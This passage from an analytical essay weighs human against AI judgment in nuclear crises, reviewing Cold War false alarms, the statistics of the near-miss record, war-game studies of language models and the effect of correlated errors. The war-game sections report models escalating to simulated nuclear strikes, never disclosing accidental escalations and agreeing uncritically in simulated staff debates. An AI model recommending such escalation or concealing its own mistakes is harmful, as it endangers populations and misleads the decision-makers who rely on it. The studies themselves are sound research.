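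Perroots later thought this had been a very narrow escape. In a 1989 memo, described in the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021), he asked what might have happened if the United States had started readying its own forces. The CIA conceded in reply that another officer in his position might have recommended a precautionary alert, with serious consequences. A presidential advisory board praised his restraint in 1990, but found that the officers involved had acted on instinct because nobody had told them how worried the Soviets might be.

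The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that Soviet leaders were never seriously afraid of the exercise. He traces most of the evidence for a war scare to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. Historians who have used Eastern European archives tend to find much less alarm than those who rely on Western sources. Other historians reply that important Soviet files are still closed, and that an accident or misunderstanding among the units handling the weapons could have been dangerous even if Moscow was calm. If Miles is right, Perroots's advice was still sensible but probably prevented much less.

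### Whose error, and whose success

Each of these incidents can count for or against human judgment, depending on which people and machines one includes:

| Incident | Machine error | Human error | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | A simulation reached the live display | Managers allowed tests on the live system | Officers checked the sensors |
| NORAD, June 1980 | A chip changed zeros to 2s | Designers made test messages look like attack reports | Officers saw that the screens disagreed |
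| Petrov, September 1983 | Software mistook sunlight for launches | Designers failed to filter out reflections | Petrov judged the alarm false |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | None known | Planners staged an exercise that looked like preparation for war | Perroots advised against an alert |

Machines erred in three of the four cases. The people who judged the warnings made no errors, while those responsible for design, testing or planning erred in all four cases. The combined system of people and machines started no wars. All of these counts are defensible, so the human error rate is either zero or 100 percent, depending on which people are counted.

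GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981) attributed the NORAD failures to procedural errors and software design, so even the "machine" errors had human causes. Before November 1979, NORAD officials asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors refused for lack of funds.

The human successes also depended on machines. NORAD officers caught one machine's error by checking the output of others. The simple rule of disbelieving any warning that working sensors contradict would have given the right answer both times. An AI adviser could have applied that rule if it had been connected to all the sensors, but not if it had received only the corrupted messages.

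The list of famous rescues also leaves out failures in similar work. Soviet air defenses shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm. Miles quotes a KGB chief as saying that they would not have fired had they known what it was, but "everything pointed in the other direction". In 1988 the crew of an American warship made a similar mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Both were false alarm errors by people under time pressure, but they are not counted as nuclear near misses because the weapons were conventional.

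### Would an AI have advised escalation?

The defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon argues in Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* that an AI trained on the doctrine of the time might have started a nuclear war in 1962 or 1983. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, almost all of Kennedy's advisers favored air strikes, and official thinking held that Soviet weapons so close to the United States were intolerable. O'Hanlon attributes Kennedy's caution to his experience of combat and of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He argues that an AI in Petrov's place might have followed a doctrine of immediate retaliation or taken the five missiles for an attack on the leadership. During Able Archer, it would probably have recommended at least a nuclear alert.

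This argument depends on a guess about what the AI would have learned. Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because a real first strike would be massive. That was conventional strategic thinking, so a machine trained on doctrine might have reached the same conclusion. Specialists dispute a different doctrine, the Soviet one of immediate retaliation. Government files up to October 1962 would also have covered the Bay of Pigs, so a system trained on them might have learned to distrust confident military advice.

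O'Hanlon's Cuban example also counts against human advisers, since humans recommended the air strikes. If an AI had agreed with them, Kennedy would have had one more bad recommendation to reject. O'Hanlon mainly objects to AI making the decision itself, and he grants that very good AI might have advised restraint, "perhaps even better than some humans would have".

Asking a current language model what it would have done in Petrov's place would not reliably show how it would have handled the warning, because its training data include accounts of the outcome. Researchers could instead train a model only on texts written before the crisis, or test a model on invented warnings with the same structure, as they have done with human volunteers.

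### What a clean record can prove

A 2014 Chatham House study, *Too Close for Comfort*, listed 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. As Unal and colleagues note, it found that human judgment had often averted disaster. Suppose the 13 cases were independent and each had a probability p of ending in nuclear war. The chance that all 13 would end without nuclear war is (1 − p)^13, which is 88 percent if p is 1 percent, 51 percent if p is 5 percent, 25 percent if p is 10 percent and 5 percent if p is about 21 percent.

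Statisticians call that last value of p the 95 percent upper bound, because any higher failure rate would have produced a record with no failures less than 5 percent of the time. For n cases without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Thirteen safe outcomes are therefore compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 21 percent. Even if developers proved that an AI adviser would fail in 5 percent of such cases, nobody could tell whether that was better or worse than the people involved.

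The bound also depends on what counts as a case. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about possible attacks and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four incidents (five by GAO's count) went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers. The last stage, a missile attack conference, brings in the president.

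| What counts as a case | Cases without nuclear war | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences on possible threats | 147 | 2 percent |
| Chatham House's near misses | 13 | 21 percent |
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 | 53 percent |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | None |

As of October 1980, the United States had never held a missile attack conference. These records therefore contain no cases from which to calculate how often a president misjudges a warning, the most important number for comparing leaders with AI advisers.

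The false alarms also provide no evidence of how often people would miss a real attack, because none of the warnings came from one. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had the same perfect record as Petrov.

### Why even 21 percent is too confident

The calculation assumes the 13 cases were independent, but four come from the Cuban Missile Crisis, two involve the same NORAD computers, and two happened within six weeks in 1983. Counting cases that share a crisis, a computer system or a period of tension as one leaves perhaps seven independent cases, which raises the bound to 35 percent.

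The 13 cases also weren't equally dangerous. Sorensen reported that Kennedy put the odds of war in October 1962 at "between one out of three and even". If one case had a 40 percent chance of ending in war and the other 12 had a 1 percent chance each, the chance of avoiding war in all 13 would be 53 percent, so a clean record would be no surprise. The average failure rate would be only 4 percent, but a leader who relied on that figure in another crisis like Cuba would badly underestimate the risk.

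Governments also keep many cases secret. The Soviet Union hid Petrov's alarm, which became public only in the 1990s. The public learned only in 2012 of another false alarm at NORAD, which lasted six seconds on May 28, 1980. The National Security Archive reports that the State Department even deleted 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's memo, from an official history it had already published.

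Adding hidden cases that ended safely would lower the upper bound, while removing cases that were never dangerous would raise it. If Able Archer and Petrov's alarm could not have led to war, 11 cases remain and the bound is 24 percent. Fewer close calls would suggest less danger, but would also leave less evidence about how well people handle it. Miles makes the related point that with so few cases, reinterpreting one can change the overall assessment.

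The last problem is that researchers can study this record only because they survived it. If each near miss had a 20 percent chance of ending in a war that killed everyone, only five or six out of 100 worlds would be left after 13 near misses. Historians in those worlds would find that people had handled every case safely, and so would historians in a surviving world where the chance was 1 percent.

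This selection effect has limits, because many nuclear wars would leave survivors. If the crew of B-59 had fired its nuclear torpedo and the fighting had stopped there, historians would have recorded it. The absence of limited nuclear use since 1945 is therefore some evidence that people and their procedures have prevented it, but not enough to estimate an error rate.

### Published estimates and luck

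Researchers who estimate the risk of nuclear war have had to fill these gaps with judgment. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the engineer Martin Hellman counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a major crisis, a rate of 6 percent a year. He assumed that a third of such events would become crises like the Cuban missile crisis, that 10 to 50 percent of those would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that 10 to 50 percent of those would become full-scale war. Multiplying these figures puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. The top of this range is 25 times the bottom because nobody knows how often people fail in such a crisis.

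In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modeled the risk that Russia or the United States would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch nuclear weapons. Their estimates ranged from about 0.02 to 7 percent a year. Baum, Robert de Neufville and Barrett later collected 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but gave no overall probability. These estimates are rates per year rather than per warning, so they could not serve as a human error rate without a count of the warnings.

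Some people who managed or studied these crises think luck explains the outcomes better than judgment does. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy in 1962, credited the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis to "plain dumb luck". The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that experts are overconfident about controlling nuclear crises because they tend to treat good outcomes as proof of good management.

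Luck certainly played some part in the four incidents. The faulty chip sent different numbers to different command posts, which made the error easier to spot. Neither NORAD alarm came during a direct military confrontation with the Soviet Union. The CIA's reply to Perroots implies that it mattered who happened to be in his job. But officers could compare satellite data with radar data because engineers had designed the system to let them. Brown told Carter that the system "corrects errors" before they cascade dangerously, and it did so in both NORAD alarms.

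The more luck helped human leaders avoid nuclear war, the weaker their record is as evidence of good judgment, and the weaker the baseline that an AI adviser would have to beat. But an AI adviser could benefit from the same luck. If a government had installed a mediocre one in 1962 and no nuclear war had followed, the adviser's makers could now claim a perfect record too.

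## People and language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers cannot calculate an error rate for leaders from the historical record, so they have turned to simulated crises, which they can run repeatedly. Several of these studies have led to headlines about AI models that readily use nuclear weapons. But few of the studies included human players, and their scenarios had no right answers for scoring either people or models.

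### Experts and models in the same crisis

The most direct comparison, though now old, is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 214 people from the military, intelligence, government and academia played a war game in 48 teams. Each team advised the president as an American aircraft carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers gave the same briefings to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and asked each model to simulate a whole team and its discussion.

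The game offered 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. By that count GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the closest to the experts, but it was also the most likely of the three to fire on the Chinese boats. GPT-3.5 fired more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, perhaps because they listed protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation last. However, all three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did.

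The experts were often aggressive too. A team of experts that had chosen a de-escalatory action in the first move had a 65 percent chance of choosing an aggressive one in the second. The chance was 73 percent for GPT-4, a difference well within the margin of error, and 86 percent for GPT-4o.

The models were much worse at disagreeing. Their simulated players made short statements and mostly agreed with one another, even when the researchers told them to argue. A president who asked one of these models to act out a staff debate would therefore have heard very little disagreement. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to what a team did.

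The main limitation for the fairness argument is that the researchers deliberately built a game with no best action. They could therefore show where the models departed from the experts, but not whether the departures were errors, and they said it was still an open question who would make fewer errors. The models also stood in for the team instead of advising it.

All three models are long out of date, and much of the later work has no human players. Rivera and colleagues had already found in 2024 that five models escalated, occasionally to nuclear strikes, in a simulation with eight invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

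### Payne's tournament

The best-known of these studies is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. No people played, and all three developers have since released newer models.

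On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. These are some of the rungs:

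| Score | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Return to Start Line | All forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
| 100 | Maximum Conventional Effort | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 350 | Nuclear Threat | Targeting the opponent's forces and demanding withdrawal |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
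| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Several tactical strikes and a threat of worse |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Targeting major cities and demanding surrender |
| 950 | Final Nuclear Warning | Preparing a strategic strike |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Attacking the capital and population centers |

Eight further options had negative scores and ranged from a symbolic concession to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest action any model took was returning to the start line, which happened 45 times. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

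The rules encouraged escalation. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but a player that held back while its opponent climbed lost territory every turn. A model trying to win had good reason to escalate, so its choices are weak evidence of what it would recommend to a president who wanted to avoid a war.

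### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, while 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's median peak on the ladder rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight deadline games. On the last turn of a race for mineral deposits, it wrote that a nuclear strike could invite retaliation but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then made a limited strike and won.

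This complicates the fairness argument, which contrasts an impaired leader with a machine that performs the same at any hour. A language model does not get tired, but a deadline that frightens a president might also change the model's advice. Payne concludes that testers should not assume that a model that looks restrained without time pressure will stay restrained under it.

However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended games, which were about alliances and rising powers. In one of the deadline scenarios, the briefing said that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, that the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation", and that only nuclear action could succeed. In another, the enemy was trying to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. To do that, someone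 would have to run the same scenario with and without a time limit.

Payne also built in accidents. Any action scoring 125 or more had a 5 to 15 percent chance of going one to three rungs higher than the player had chosen. The player learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. This happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling the opponent that an escalation was unintended, but none did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. In the terms used for warnings, these misreadings were false alarms, although the opponents had little evidence that the escalations were accidental.

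Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 in one and 950 in the other, and the simulation raised both to 1000. Gemini deliberately chose the third war on the fourth turn of a game. The essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* bases its headline on these numbers to show how an accurate count can produce a misleading news story.

### What the 95 percent counts

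Reports differ on whether the 95 percent figure from Payne's games refers to nuclear signaling or tactical nuclear use. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signaling, but the article quotes Payne giving the same figure for tactical use. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 percent.

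Both 95 percent figures appear in Payne's paper, and both mean 20 games out of 21. One is the share of games in which both sides reached at least 125, the level of nuclear signaling, and the other is the share in which at least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne calls tactical use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went above 125 in 40 turns. Live Science probably counted players instead of games. Claude reached 450 in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent, an average of 76 percent.

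Even "tactical use in 95 percent of games" is a little too strong, because two of the rungs above 450 are threats. A player that jumped straight to threatening cities would count as having used tactical weapons without firing any. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear weapons therefore went off in 17 to 20 of the 21 games, and accidents may have caused some of the strikes.

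Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, a short essay on the study, says that opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after tactical nuclear use. In the study itself, 25 percent is the rate for all nuclear-level actions, including signals and threats. For tactical use and above, the study gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another. All three figures support Payne's point that nuclear strikes rarely made opponents back down, but none is precise enough to serve as an error rate.

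### Asking the same question five times

In August 2026, researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI published a simpler test with no opponent and no points. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes 151 scenarios by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state whether to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

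The models chose one of the two nuclear options, threat or use, in 8 to 23 percent of escalation answers. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, did so least often, and GLM, another Chinese model, most often. Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

The answers were also unstable. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, with rates from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. This is a demanding standard, and a model can miss it often while usually giving the same answer. If every prompt were alike and a model gave its most common answer 84.5 percent of the time, all five would match in about 43 percent of cases (0.845 to the fifth power). The more worrying result is that on 24 percent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear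 one in others, so a president who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

An adviser can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

Which country the models advised mattered more than alarming language. On average, they chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in policy. In a sample of answers the researchers reviewed, a quarter of those written for China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by 8.3 percentage points at most. Payne saw a much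 larger shift in GPT-5.2, which suggests that his deadlines, scoring rules or more extreme scenarios caused much of it.

Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, partly because experts disagree so much that a fair sample would have to be large. They recommend that someone collect them. Until then, nobody can say whether 43 percent is worse than people would do. An official who considered the same crisis on five nights might also give inconsistent answers.

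### How much the set-up matters

Small changes in how people use a model can greatly change its advice. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran one of Rivera's scenarios with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score by 48 percent, from 6.37 to 3.33. In a separate test at the original temperature, asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent, to 2.76, and eliminated the few nuclear actions. Giving the model a summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent.

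The researchers conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they tested only one small model and did not measure whether the simulated nations achieved their goals. Less escalation is an improvement only if the original escalation was a mistake.

The language a model works in can also affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a game against an enemy that could not retaliate. The instructions told the models to win and did not mention civilians. In the version where its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a follow-up with English prompts, the model launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. A government that tested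 an adviser in only one language would therefore know little about the advice an ally might get in another.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results show how much depends on the test:

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 reached nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | 17 percent of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 100 percent of games |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation scenarios | Under 2 percent of answers |
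| Touchent, in English | 100 percent of runs |

Payne's rows include the two high-level threats. Even allowing for that, the same model looks peaceful or dangerous depending on the rules, the scoring and the instructions. An AI adviser therefore has no single rate of nuclear use, and leaders have no single error rate to compare it with.

### Officials who would not push the button

The best evidence on how senior people behave in simulated nuclear crises comes from the Cold War. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied declassified records of war games in which American officials and officers faced possible nuclear war. The players generally decided against nuclear attacks because they feared retaliation, worried about their country's reputation, or thought conventional weapons would work better.

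The evidence described by Ludvik (2019) in *Article Review 120* covers 26 games from 1958 to 1972. Players mentioned deterrence as a reason for restraint in 12 games, practicality in nine and reputation in eight, but ethics in only three. In one game, the designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still could not see how using them would stop further attacks. The officials were also much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s.

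Ludvik finds about a quarter of the study's classifications of players' reasons debatable, and the published descriptions of many scenarios are only a few words long. One is just called a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out, it is unsurprising that the players did not use nuclear weapons. So the games do not provide a rate of restraint that can be compared with a model's.

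Ordinary Americans appear much more willing to use nuclear weapons. In a 2013 study, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked people about destroying a terrorist nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. In 2017, Sagan and Valentino asked about a hypothetical war with Iran in which a nuclear attack on a city would save about 20,000 American soldiers. About 60 percent said they would approve, whether the attack killed 100,000 civilians or two million.

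These answers are a poor baseline for a president. *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by Pauly, notes that "the public does not make decisions about using nuclear weapons". People answering a survey have no staff and no responsibility for the result, and in these two scenarios the enemy could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The surveys do show that how a model is judged depends heavily on which people researchers compare it with. A model that recommended a nuclear strike half the time in the Iran scenario would seem restrained compared with the public but reckless compared with Pauly's officials, if they behaved there as they did in their own games.

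### Do people use nuclear weapons freely in games too?

One objection to Payne's study is that games make everyone more willing to use nuclear weapons. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, recalls Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Nobody dies in a game, and players may escalate out of curiosity or to win. *Politically unthinkable* examines why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but have not been used in practice since 1945, and suggests designing scenarios that include the political difficulty of using them.

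The difference in incentives is a strong objection to comparing nuclear use in nearly every game of Payne's study with its absence from real crises since 1945. Many readers will make that comparison, and Payne himself calls the rates "remarkably high" by historical standards. But the games awarded points for escalating, while leaders in real crises had cities to lose. Perhaps people playing the same 21 games would also have used nuclear weapons in most of them.

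The objection has limits, because Pauly's officials were also playing games and usually held back from using nuclear weapons. There is also some evidence that replacing people with machines increased nuclear use in war games long before language models existed. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes war games in the 1950s at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military, and contrasts face-to-face play with the computer-based games that soon followed. Lamparth and colleagues cite that history for the finding that computer models played more "rationally" than people but used nuclear weapons more. This finding is a reason to test whether today's language models also differ from people, but it isn't evidence about them, because the early programs had almost nothing in common with them.

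People may also reveal things in a game that a count of nuclear strikes misses. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the data from war games "fundamentally, human data", because players bring their professional habits and their own tolerance for risk. When an official refuses to strike and can explain why, researchers learn something about real officials. A model can also produce an explanation, but it may have learned it from the strategic literature.

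The simplest test would be to have experienced officials play Payne's game under the same rules. Even a few dozen games would show whether the models or the scoring contributed more to the nuclear strikes.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies tests the kind of leader the fairness argument is about. Lamparth and colleagues recorded their players' age, gender, education and experience, but did not deprive them of sleep or give them alcohol. Pauly's officials played to gain insight, without their country's survival at stake. The public surveys asked people for their opinions. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human participants.

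The closest evidence on tired decision-makers comes from experiments such as Olsen's with sleep-deprived naval cadets, but those cadets did not face a nuclear crisis and had no AI adviser. The claim that an AI adviser would outperform an exhausted president relies on combining a study of tired people doing one task with a study of language models doing another, so it is a guess about what a direct comparison would find.

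### An experiment that would test the argument

*Evidence of the unthinkable* and similar studies have already used war games as experiments, in which researchers change one factor and compare many plays. Researchers could test the fairness argument directly by changing two factors, sleep and AI advice, and comparing four groups: rested and tired teams, each with and without AI advice.

Each team might have a leader and two staff members with military or government experience. The tired teams would sleep about five hours a night for several nights, as leaders might in a long crisis, and play at three in the morning. The AI adviser would see the same evidence as the team and give its own advice, mistakes included, because scripted advice would not show where a language model fails. Some rested and some tired teams could get a one-page checklist instead of the adviser, to find out whether the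 adviser does more than remind people to check the radar.

The designers would need to know whether each warning reflected a real attack. They could have a computer decide this at random and then generate satellite, radar and intelligence reports with known error rates. They would include enough real attacks to measure missed-warning errors, which cannot be measured from the historical record, and would tell the players how common attacks were in the game. They would also invent all the events, so that a model could not rely on training data about real cases such as Petrov's alarm.

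This design would separate bad judgment from bad luck. Suppose the evidence makes an attack 30 percent likely, the two errors are equally harmful, and the attack turns out to be real. A team that waited has made a missed-warning error, but it judged the evidence correctly. Researchers could compare each team's estimates with the best possible ones to tell whether tiredness or AI advice had affected its reasoning or whether its results were only due to luck.

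Imagine that the teams made these errors per 100 warnings, counting both kinds of error equally:

| Team | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 10 | 12 |
| Tired | 24 | 16 |

Per 100 warnings, the adviser prevents eight errors among tired teams and adds two among rested ones, so its overall value depends on how often leaders are tired. If leaders are tired for a share t of warnings, the adviser prevents 8t − 2(1 − t) errors per 100 warnings, which is positive only when t is above 20 percent. It would add about 1.8 errors per 100 warnings if leaders were tired in one crisis out of 50, but it would help considerably if they were usually tired by the time a serious warning came. A government could try to use the adviser only when the leader was tired, but tired people often fail to notice how impaired they are, so someone else would have to judge whether the leader was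 tired.

The experiment would need about 390 judged warnings in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 24 to 16 percent. If each team judged 20 warnings, it would need about 20 teams per group, or 80 across the four groups, compared with the 48 that Lamparth and colleagues recruited. The number needed would be higher in practice, because a team that misreads one warning will probably misread similar ones.

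### What the experiment still could not show

A good result for the adviser would be the first direct support for the fairness argument, but the evidence would come from officers in a simulator. Researchers could raise the stakes by paying players for accuracy or having them play in front of their superiors, but neither would create pressure close to that of possibly losing a city. Heads of government are also unlikely to volunteer for a study that requires several nights of short sleep.

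The share of crises in which leaders are impaired would have to be estimated from history, which has too few cases. The scenarios would also contain only the kinds of false alarm their designers had imagined. Before 1979, few designers would have thought to include a training simulation appearing by mistake on the live screens. In a real crisis, an adversary who had studied the AI adviser might feed it false information, and randomly generated evidence cannot show how well the adviser would resist this.

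The experiment could also miss rare disasters. If the adviser went through 390 warnings without recommending a catastrophic strike, the true rate of such recommendations could still be as high as 0.8 percent, by the same calculation that leaves the human record so uncertain. The result would also apply only to the model and instructions tested. Elbaum and Panter more than halved their model's escalation score with a prompt of under 50 words, so a government that changed the prompt or switched to a newer model would have to repeat at least part of the experiment.

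## Why correlated errors change the comparison

Radar is a useful check on satellite warnings, even if it is no more accurate, because different things fool it. An AI adviser can help a leader for the same reason. But it cannot correct him on the warnings they both misjudge, even if it makes fewer errors overall.

Error correlation is the degree to which two judges err in the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are independent, 1 if they always err together, and negative if each tends to be right where the other is wrong. A joint failure is a case in which the leader and the adviser are both wrong. Supporters and critics of AI advisers mostly argue about error rates, but how often joint failures happen also depends on error correlation.

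### How often both are wrong

Call the leader's error rate p(h), the adviser's error rate p(a) and the correlation between their errors r. The joint failure rate is then:

p(h)p(a) + r × √[p(h)(1 − p(h))p(a)(1 − p(a))]

This follows from the definition of correlation. If each judge scores 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the product of the two scores is 1 only when both judges are wrong, so the average product is the joint failure rate. If the errors were independent, that average would be p(h)p(a). The covariance is the actual average minus p(h)p(a), and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses it to measure how far human and AI errors overlap. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two scores' standard deviations, each of which is √[p(1 − p)] for a judge with error rate p.

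Suppose that a leader mistakes 10 percent of harmless events for attacks and that his government can choose between two advisers. The accurate adviser is wrong about only 5 percent of these events, but its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with his. The independent adviser is wrong about 15 percent, and its errors have no correlation with his. Over 1,000 harmless events, they would do this:

| | Accurate adviser | Independent adviser |
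|---|---|---|
| Adviser's errors | 50 | 150 |
| Joint failures | 44 | 15 |
| Leader's errors that the adviser gets right | 56 | 85 |
| Adviser's errors that the leader gets right | 6 | 135 |

If the leader acts only when he and the adviser both see an attack, he will act on 4.4 percent of harmless events with the accurate adviser and 1.5 percent with the independent one. The independent adviser is therefore the better check on the leader's false alarms, even though it is less accurate on its own.

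The example uses a high correlation. Two judges with different error rates cannot always err together. If the leader errs in 10 percent of cases and the adviser in 5 percent, the correlation between their errors cannot exceed 0.69. At that maximum, the leader also gets wrong every case that the adviser gets wrong.

### Deferring, agreeing and missing attacks

The result reverses if the leader defers to the adviser. He will then act on 5 percent of harmless events with the accurate adviser and 15 percent with the independent one. The correlation makes no difference because his own judgment no longer affects the decision. Comparing error rates, as the fairness argument does, is therefore the right test for a machine that replaces the leader's judgment, but not for one that checks it.

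Requiring agreement also has a price. Suppose the same error rates and correlations apply when the attack is real. A leader who acts only if the adviser agrees will now miss an attack whenever either of them is wrong:

| Arrangement | Harmless events treated as attacks | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Leader defers to the accurate adviser | 5 percent | 5 percent |
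| Leader and accurate adviser must agree | 4.4 percent | 10.6 percent |
| Leader and independent adviser must agree | 1.5 percent | 23.5 percent |

Giving the accurate adviser a veto prevents only slightly more false alarm errors than deferring to that adviser would, and it leads to twice as many missed attacks. Giving the independent adviser a veto prevents far more false alarm errors but more than doubles the leader's missed warning errors.

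The choice between the two vetoes depends on what share of warnings are real and how bad each error is. If both errors are equally harmful, the independent adviser's veto is better when fewer than about 18 percent of warnings are real. If a mistaken war would be nine times as bad as a late response, that threshold rises to 67 percent. Every recorded warning has been false, which favors the independent adviser. But that adviser's veto is more dangerous for a state that would lose its missiles by waiting than for one with submarines at sea.

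A leader could also treat disagreement as a reason to look again. When he and the accurate adviser disagree about a harmless event, he is wrong 90 percent of the time, so he would do well to change his mind. He is wrong only 39 percent of the time when he disagrees with the independent adviser about such an event, so that disagreement is a reason to ask for more evidence. Getting more evidence is easy in a crisis that lasts a week but may be impossible in one that lasts ten minutes.

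### Hard cases and shared mistakes

Two judges who have never met can make correlated errors because some cases are hard for both. If half of all crises are easy and half are hard, and the leader and the adviser each err in 1 percent of easy crises and 19 percent of hard ones, each has an overall error rate of 10 percent. If their errors were independent across all crises, both would be wrong in 1 percent of them. But if their errors were independent only within each type of crisis, both would be wrong in 0.01 percent of easy crises and 3.6 percent of hard ones, an average of 1.8 percent.

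Nearly all of these joint failures happen in hard crises, where a leader most wants a second opinion. The correlation is only 0.09, yet it almost doubles the joint failure rate. That rate depends heavily on whether people and machines find the same crises hard. If the leader's hard crises were easy for the adviser, and vice versa, it would fall to 0.19 percent.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the theory of shared difficulty for computer programs in 1985. Engineers had hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the programs' outputs by vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers from two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that read radar data and determined whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran the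 programs on a million random inputs and found that several failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

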